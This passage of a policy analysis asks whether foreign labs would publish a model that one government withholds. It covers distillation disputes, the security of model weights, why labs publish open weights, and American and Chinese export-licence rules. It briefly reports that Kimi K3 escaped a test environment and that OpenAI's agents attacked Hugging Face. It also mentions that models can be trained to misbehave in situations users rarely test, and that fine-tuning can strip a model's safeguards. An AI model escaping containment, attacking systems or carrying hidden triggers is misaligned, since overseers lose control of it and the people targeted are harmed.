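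The three companies Anthropic had named did not respond publicly at first, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies the day after their advisory. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, an American official told Reuters.

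Beijing also has a stake in preventing unauthorized distillation, since Chinese models could be targets. FDD cites a report that the commerce ministry discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling them.

It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese labs catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security favours sanctions on the labs but concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any of them. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and most of their evidence is not public. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, which would be strong evidence of who was responsible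 but not of how much distillation helped.

Chinese developers can also distill from open-weight models, which no provider can cut off. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this practice to keep growing because the best open-weight models are now so strong. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

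A government that keeps a dangerous model off the market also closes this route, at least until someone sells or publishes a comparable model. Followers will probably take longer to match a model kept off the market than one sold to millions of people.

### What governments have done about distillation

So far, the United States has mostly issued warnings and prepared penalties. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios promised to share information with American labs and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would create a public list of the companies responsible, give the executive branch 180 days to identify them, and allow but not require the president to freeze their property. Just Security considers that discretion useful because the president could offer not to freeze a lab's property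 if it stopped.

The administration has been reluctant to use its existing powers. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. In mid-November, the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to statements like his. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American campaign as a sign of unease over China's progress, especially its open models.

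The labs therefore rely mainly on their own defences. The September advisory recommends that they get better at detecting unusual accounts and prompts, share more information with one another and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Altered answers make poorer training data, but they would also mislead any honest customer the lab wrongly suspected. Labs that share information may break antitrust law, because they are competitors. Just Security reports that uncertainty about the law has limited cooperation, and it recommends official guidance followed by a statutory exemption.

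### Keeping the weights from thieves

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including the long-task abilities that distillation tends to lose. The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and the Mistral leak of January 2024 both involved files that the developer had already given to outsiders. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked file was a compressed version of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Labs that never hand out their weights avoid this kind of leak, though their own staff and any cloud company that hosts the model could still leak them.

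Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by break-in in 2026 or earlier. This is only mildly reassuring, because spies don't announce their successes, and a victim may not notice the theft or may choose not to disclose it.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to steal a lab's weights and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a lab at that level would probably stop.

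| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of such an attacker for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable state hackers in their routine operations | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
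| 5 | The same states when the target is a top priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

For the higher levels, Nevo and colleagues advise labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give few people access and plan for disloyal employees. They also recommend hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while chips are using them. They thought the fifth level was beyond what labs could then achieve and would probably require help from national security agencies. These security measures slow researchers down by restricting how they can handle the model they are studying.

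The labs' own statements place their security well below the top of RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, its standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, and states that specifically target the company. That is close to RAND's third level but falls short of it on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend the second level for models that could substantially help someone build biological weapons, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. These were targets for future models, not ratings of the company's defences. The framework also argued that one lab's security achieves much less if other labs don't adopt similar protections, since a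 thief can choose the least protected lab with a comparable model.

Among other measures, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its protected systems, which makes large files slow to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a lab set the limit at 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy the model over the network, and the lab might notice in that time. Know-how is harder to guard than weights partly because the same limit would hardly slow someone stealing documents. A few thousand pages could leave within minutes.

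### Why a stolen model usually stays secret

Theft gives a model to one more party but does not by itself make it public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups wait for an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Theft, distillation and foreign releases each have a yearly rate, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of these rates. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, partly because attackers can use routes such as theft that most defenders cannot.

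A planner waiting for a public release can estimate how often theft will produce one by multiplying the rate of theft by the chance that the thief publishes. If thieves took a frontier model once every five years on average and one in twenty published it, theft would produce a public model about once a century. Both numbers are invented, but even a fairly high rate of theft leads to few releases if most thieves don't publish.

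A state that steals a model's weights has good reasons to keep them secret. If it published them, all its rivals would have the same model, and it would lose the advantage the weights give it. Publication would also alert the victim, who could look for the intruder, fix the weakness and perhaps trace the copy. Without publishing the weights, the state can still use the model for its own operations and study it to find flaws in products built on it. It could also pass the weights to a domestic lab, which could distil them without a provider monitoring the process and then release the resulting model. Some of the stolen ability would then reach the public, though later and in a weaker form.

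A state that stole a model might publish it if it wanted to embarrass or disrupt the United States more than it wanted an advantage for itself. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. Many analysts suspected Russia was behind the group, though nobody has proved it. Criminals soon used one of the tools, and North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

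Stolen weights are more likely to be published if the thief is an employee with a cause, an activist, or a criminal group that threatens to release them unless the lab pays. RAND's third security level is meant to stop most such thieves. The attackers who can get past it are mainly states, which usually gain more by keeping the weights to themselves.

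## Why developers publish weights, and when they hold them back

Most thieves would keep a stolen model to themselves, so a planner who counts on public weights depends mainly on developers that choose to publish. Although publishing gives competitors the result of an expensive training run, several of the strongest Chinese labs publish most of their models, and Meta and OpenAI have published some of theirs. Whether they would publish a model as capable as the one a government has held back depends on what they gain from publishing and whether they would still gain it once they catch up with the leaders.

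### What a developer gains

A newcomer has to persuade people to leave the models they already use, and free weights make a new model cheap to try. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, built a large following this way. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen models passed one billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in January 2026, and outside developers had made 113,000 variations of them. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same file many times, but Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama by the same measure.

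Published weights also help a Chinese company win trust abroad. A foreign bank that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to China, and nobody in China can cut off its access. Openness can win over an American company too. Graylin and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in its defence after a closed American model refused to help.

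Outsiders improve a published model at their own expense. Hugging Face (2026) worked with Meta so that several popular programs could run a small Meta model, Muse Glimmer, on the day it came out. Chip makers also help, because doing so can increase their sales. At the Shanghai conference in July, Huawei and at least four other Chinese companies showed systems labelled as tested or ready for leading Chinese models. Open weights make this easier, because the chip maker can adapt its hardware and software to the model without waiting for the developer. Most of the income from extra chip sales goes to the chip maker rather than the lab, but Alibaba designs both chips and models.

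Alibaba also rents out computing power. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who run a small Qwen model on their own computers will later need the cloud for larger jobs. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud products at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. This fits Wu's argument but doesn't prove it, because demand for AI computing was rising almost everywhere.

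There is less evidence that publishing weights helps with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing earns a company respect and makes it attractive to talented people. Researchers like others to use their work, but nobody seems to have measured how many choose an employer for that reason.

National prestige matters more to the Chinese government than to most labs. President Xi Jinping centred his Shanghai speech on openness, and officials present Chinese models as an affordable alternative for countries that fear exclusion from American technology. DeepSeek benefits directly from this prestige. Graylin reports that the company is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support.

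The other Chinese labs need customers, and few people in China pay for text models. According to Graylin, people there do pay for video generation, and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. Publishing weights helps the labs find foreign customers, but it also lets foreign cloud companies sell the same models.

### When selling access pays better

A simple calculation shows why a follower and a leader might choose differently. Suppose a developer would earn *C* from a model by keeping the weights private. If it publishes them, customers spend a total of *T* on the model across all the companies that host it, and the developer keeps a share *k* of that. Publishing earns more if *k* × *T* is greater than *C*.

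A hypothetical follower might earn $100 million from a closed model because most customers prefer the leader's. If publishing the weights raised total spending on the follower's model to $1 billion and the follower kept a fifth, it would earn $200 million and should publish. A leader that already earns $10 billion from a closed model would earn only $3 billion from the same share, even if publishing raised total spending to $15 billion. At that share, a developer earns more by publishing only if total spending on its model rises more than fivefold.

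A lab that is short of chips has more reason to publish weights, because it can't serve all its potential customers and so loses less when someone else serves them. A restrictive licence also makes publishing more attractive, because it lets the developer keep more of the model's value. Meta's licence for its largest open model, for example, lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use, so Meta can still charge some companies.

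Investors usually push developers to hold weights back. Alibaba aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure. Customers who can get its best model only from Alibaba are more likely to rent that infrastructure. Several Chinese developers have listed their shares or are preparing to, and public shareholders may be less patient than a founder who values openness for its own sake.

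Legal liability is also a reason for caution. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies published weights and causes harm. Under European rules, a company that substantially changes a model can count as its new provider, but the original developer keeps some duties. A rich company has more to lose from this uncertainty than a small start-up does.

### Developers that changed course

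Some of the largest developers have opened and closed their models more than once.

| Date | Developer and model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Published |
| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Kept private |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Kept private |
| August 2026 | Meta, Muse Glimmer | Published |
| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Published |
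| November 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Kept private |

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had last published a language model's weights in 2019, with GPT-2. It first tested how well the larger version of gpt-oss could help with biological work that normally requires hands-on experience. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights could add to publicly available biological capabilities, but other open-weight models had scored about as well. OpenAI also had little commercial reason to hold gpt-oss back, since it released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later.

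Meta published its Llama models for years, but changed its strategy after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. It kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave safety as the reason. In an interview cited in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, he said that the model had triggered warnings in high-risk areas early in training, "particularly around bio risk". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* partly supports this account, since the company's evaluators judged that without safeguards the model had probably reached its "high risk" category in chemistry and biology.

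The Next Web (2026) suggested a commercial motive, since open weights would have given away Meta's new designs while it was trying to catch up. Both explanations could be true, and Meta's later decisions fit both. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. In an accompanying essay, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that concentrating power over AI was itself dangerous, and said independent directors would gain the authority to approve the safety criteria for releases.

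In October Meta published a much larger model based on Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that this version had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention whether Meta's testers tried to remove the safeguards, which anyone with the weights could attempt by training the model further. Publishing the model also gave away less capability by then. In Meta's own results, cited in Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85, although Meta's model did better at choosing and using tools. A planner in Beijing who had waited for Muse Spark would have received a version of it after six months, but Meta kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, closed.

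Alibaba moved in the opposite direction. It kept Qwen3-Max and its other leading models closed through at least April 2026, while offering open models in what it called "developer-friendly sizes". It may then have loosened this policy, because Business Standard listed Qwen3.8-Max among the open-weight models in August. If so, Alibaba soon tightened it again. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company launched Qwen4-Max without weights and promised smaller open versions. Alibaba claimed the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests.

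Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models and that Alibaba had made a business decision. That account was plausible at the time, but it is less certain for Qwen4-Max because Beijing had proposed export restrictions the month before its launch.

### Developers that kept publishing

DeepSeek intends to keep publishing, according to Graylin, and it can afford to as long as the state and its other owners don't demand a profit. Xiaomi gives up little income by publishing its MiMo models because it makes its money from phones, cars and household devices. Mistral sells European customers some independence from American suppliers, partly through weights they can run themselves. Even so, it kept its first Large model closed in 2024 before publishing Mistral Large 3.

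Moonshot and Z.AI are more informative cases, because both depend on selling access to their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 although it was one of the strongest models in China. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then more users gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company released the weights last, after finishing its safety tests. Planners should therefore not assume that a model's weights are public when it launches.

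These companies have often published their weights, even when they were close behind the closed American models. None has yet had a clear overall lead over those models, so we can't infer from their record what they would do if they were ahead.

### Publishing a model without its most dangerous abilities

A developer can also publish a model without the ability that made another government hold its own model back. Chinese companies began to do something like this with cyberattack abilities in 2026. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's latest models also had weaker offensive and better defensive abilities. Ding and Anderson do not state whether Tencent and Moonshot published their models' full weights.

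The companies had practical reasons for caution. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects cyber abilities, and soon biological ones, to become strong enough to do real harm. The reductions also followed Beijing's proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been preparing for the ban.

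The effect of such a reduction depends on how the developer makes it. The easiest method is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little further training. "Unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers defeated these methods with as few as ten training examples, none of them related to the supposedly erased subject.

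Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still put the missing information into a prompt, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well in models a hundred times larger.

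Filtering training data may also work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. A model can write good software without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but finding a weakness in a program requires much the same understanding of code as repairing it. Removing texts about hacking while keeping a model's coding ability may therefore leave much of its hacking skill in place or easy to restore. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such texts from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate all the risk.

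A model released with one ability reduced may not help people who were planning to use that ability. A security team that cannot get a withheld American cyber model, for example, might wait for a Chinese equivalent so it can test its own systems. If the Chinese model is as good at coding but worse at attacking networks, the team still lacks the capability it wanted. Attackers have more reason than most defenders to spend money on restoring the ability, so the reduction may delay defenders longer than attackers.

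### What developers check before publishing

Tse and colleagues propose four considerations for deciding whether a model is safe enough to publish: where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society can withstand the harm. They would stop a release when the first three together risk more harm than society can withstand. They do not give a formula for combining these judgements, so two developers could apply the framework in good faith and reach different decisions.

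Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that someone else could make from it, by training it for harmful tasks, editing its weights and trying to remove its safeguards. They also set a lower cap on capability for open models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and monitoring that a closed model has.

Developers also need to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already obtain. An open model that exceeds the best closed ones would receive the most intensive tests, including outside audits, while a model well below them would need only light checks. The developer would then classify the model as green, yellow or red. It could publish a green model in full, give selected users access to a yellow one while considering further steps, and suspend the release of a red one.

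Comparing each release with earlier ones can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose developers accept any model that raises the best published score on a test of dangerous knowledge by no more than two points. Ten acceptable releases could then raise the score by 20 points. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend for this reason, but a single developer has little control over what others publish.

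Comparing each new model with existing tools and models also links the labs' decisions. Once one lab publishes a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds almost nothing, as OpenAI could with gpt-oss. If the lab most willing to publish stops, the others lose that argument. This holds even when the labs answer to different governments. The claim that someone abroad will soon publish counts for little, because the comparison includes only what already exists.

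Developers often test a model for danger without specifying who might misuse it, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhang proposes that they first write down six characteristics of the attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and available time. A model might give little help to a lone beginner with a weekend to spare but a great deal to a trained group with a laboratory and two years, and a trial with students would miss the danger from the group.

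Defining the attacker makes a test clearer, but the result may still be uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring how customers used that model, but a developer with the same doubts about an open model would have to settle them before publication. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, says current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

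Both proposals rely on developers to apply them. Z.AI, which helped write the open-weight framework, has an interest in rules that permit most releases, but its staged release of GLM-5.3 shows it has already accepted some delay. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and opposes a blanket ban on open weights.

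### Whether openness outlasts success

Many observers see publishing weights as a strategy for labs that are behind. They think a lab publishes to attract users while few people would pay for its models, then keeps its best ones private once it catches up. Alibaba fits this pattern well, because it began keeping its flagship models private after Qwen had become extremely popular. Meta and OpenAI fit a weaker version of the pattern, in which they publish models when they already have something better to sell, so outsiders eventually get a strong model but rarely the best one.

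Others see openness as a lasting business and national choice, a view supported by DeepSeek's plans and Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3. Even if Chinese labs succeed, they would at first still have good reasons to stay open, such as foreign customers' distrust of Chinese services and the shortage of chips. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, sees Xi's speech as the culmination of a long-term policy. But she thinks the policy is broader than publishing weights, and that China could pursue it by sharing knowledge and infrastructure instead. A government can therefore remain committed to openness in her sense without letting a lab publish its strongest model.

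The follower's strategy better explains the large companies' behaviour, while the smaller labs and DeepSeek give some support to the other reading. A planner can reasonably expect several capable labs to want to publish good models for the next year or two, but has much less reason to assume that they will publish their best model as soon as it is ready, or that the published version will keep every ability. DeepSeek looks the most committed to publishing, but because the state owns part of it, that commitment depends on the Chinese government as well as on its founder.

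## What governments forbid or license

The third premise of the claim that someone abroad will release a withheld model anyway is that a lab's government will let it publish its best model. This premise can change faster than the others because a ministry can write a rule in less time than a lab needs to train a model. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China nor the European Union forbids developers to publish a model's weights merely because the model is very capable. But China has proposed requiring licenses to export such models, and the United States has used a letter to cut off customers worldwide from two closed models.

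### The American licence that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies. The rule also covered closed weights produced abroad on advanced American chips, so BIS was claiming authority over labs with little other connection to the United States.

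BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could already download something better. An American developer could therefore have published its weights to the whole world without a licence, but would have needed one to give the same weights to a single bank in India.

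Under a long-standing policy, American export law generally does not cover published technology that anyone can obtain freely. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open model weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act later.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how BIS would have handled applications. Biden had already used the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in a 2023 executive order, and ChinaTalk points out that California's SB 53 and China's October draft use it too. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need California's permission to release a model.

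### The letter to Anthropic

The next American control on a model had no published threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, wrote to Anthropic telling it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

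A partial ban would probably have been hard to carry out. A company that sells access online usually knows which country a payment comes from but not the user's citizenship, and many of its American business customers employ foreigners.

The department granted exemptions on 26 June, and the models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. On 22 June, a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government had listed the ban among the measures that local exporters should know about. Its 6 July issue listed the withdrawal of an "export-control order" on Anthropic's models. Chinese officials thus had a recent American example of treating model access as an export while their own ministries were working on a draft.

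The letter worked because Anthropic could switch the models off. A similar letter to Meta today would not affect the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded. It is less clear whether the department could stop an American company that was about to publish a model's weights. Export law's exemption for published technology would favour the company. The constitution might too, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, but the law is unsettled on whether a file of weights counts as speech.

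### Chinese models inside the United States

The US government cannot directly control what a Chinese lab publishes, but it can try to stop Americans from using what the lab releases. In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, a dispute broke out in the United States over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models there.

One reason for restrictions is security, because a developer can train a model to misbehave in situations that users are unlikely to test. Another is distillation, since a lab that copied an American model this way can use the result to win American customers. But restrictions would deprive American start-ups and researchers of free models that everyone else could still use.

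Existing government powers don't fit published weights well. Several American states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025, but the bans bind only public employees. Adding a lab to the Entity List limits what American companies may send it but doesn't stop them from using weights it has already published. The Commerce Department can also prohibit dealings in technology from hostile countries, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Kaspersky's customers depended on continual updates from the company, whereas a model's weights keep working without further contact with the developer.

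If the president used emergency economic powers to freeze a lab's property, Americans could no longer pay the lab or sign contracts with it. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A ban on downloading weights could face the same objection. Congress could avoid it by passing a specific law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics thought it could have made downloading DeepSeek's models a crime, but it did not become law.

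Since July, the US administration has mostly threatened penalties for distillation. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies. In October, Z.AI was still offering its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Even a complete American ban would not affect the third premise, because Moonshot doesn't need US permission to publish in Beijing. But it would weaken the second premise, since a lab that can't win American customers has less to gain from publishing.

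### How China came to propose licences

China controls exports of civilian know-how through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, first published in 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones (Xinhua, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*). In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, China added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, for which other countries depend on Chinese producers.

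In July 2026 Xi praised openness in AI in a speech in Shanghai, while ministries met to discuss controlling the country's leading models and the commerce ministry discussed criminal penalties for distilling them. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that officials had started preparing the licensing revision in the first half of the year and had consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Its report, which etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) summarises, also quotes two Beijing lawyers who said that officials had adjusted some of the AI limits since a first draft a few months earlier. Xi's speech and the licences were therefore probably parts of one policy, and the draft's treatment of open models supports this.

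On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and the other 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. In answers to reporters, which ITHome reprinted, it said it had included AI mainly to keep dangerous tools away from "non-state actors" and other malicious users, and to encourage open source and cooperation. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China holds a growing advantage.

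### Which models would need a licence

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the network's design, and methods for making training and inference faster. A lab could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner even if it did not share the weights.

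By October, no Chinese model had reached the first threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but ChinaTalk counts four with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The parameter count is therefore the stricter limit for Chinese labs, mostly because these models are sparse. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion at a time. By the usual formula for training compute, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, almost five times as many as it used for Qwen3-Max.

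A lab could stay below that limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though this would become a disadvantage if the best models kept growing. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking may concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, and the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking. A modest model could qualify because many people use it. Officials would have considerable discretion over borderline cases, but a Chinese model that could replace the best American one, which is the kind that matters most to a planner, would almost certainly be in the top ten, however few parameters it had.

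Separate entries concern training data. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and offered as services. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the licensing entry exempts models whose important data was lawfully public. It also exempts models if the developer met several safety conditions and important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, which would be 36 billion tokens for a model trained on 36 trillion.

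The important-data entry and the 2-trillion-parameter threshold are probably separate tests, so a model above the threshold would need a licence even if it were trained only on public data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat them as separate, and Yuyuan Tantian said that the data rule applies to models of any size. The Straits Times describes the two as one combined test, under which such a model would need no licence.

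### Publishing, selling and the ban on cyber tools

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how the model goes abroad. The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry's answers lead to these results for a model that meets one of the three thresholds.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
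| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, for which the ministry promises an automatic licence |
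| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

China's draft thus doesn't restrict foreigners' use of a model that stays on its developer's machines, as the American directive of June did. Under the repealed American rule, a developer could have published a model without asking anyone, whereas a Chinese developer would have to declare the publication first. The ministry says, however, that exports with an automatic licence can basically go ahead as soon as the company declares them.

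If the automatic licences work as promised, publishing a model's weights will be easier than selling them to a single foreign bank. An ordinary licence requires two steps, according to a 2025 guide to Chinese technology exports on the legal site Mondaq. Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which reviews the technology together with science officials. After signing, the exporter applies again for the licence itself. Chinese regulations allow 30 working days for the first step and 15 for the second, or about nine weeks. This procedure is designed for a contract with a known customer, so it would suit a public download badly even if officials were willing to approve one.

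The promise of automatic licences covers only restricted technologies, not banned ones. The draft would ban AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it meets certain technical limits and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents meant for highly sensitive settings, such as defence. AI-assisted methods for finding software weaknesses would need a licence.

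A general-purpose model can be good at both finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. If officials decided that the ban covered such a model, its developer could not publish it at all. If they applied the ban only to specialised attack tools, the developer could expect an automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a product's actual functions and intended use as well as its technical measurements, and these criteria could support either decision. The uncertainty is greatest for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, the kind of model a foreign planner is most likely to be waiting for.

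### Registration and the Manus case

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that imposed such an interim duty. Exporters must decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. They must name the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

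Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses foreigners to use technology that is in China, or puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add cases. The announcement does not explicitly list publication, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

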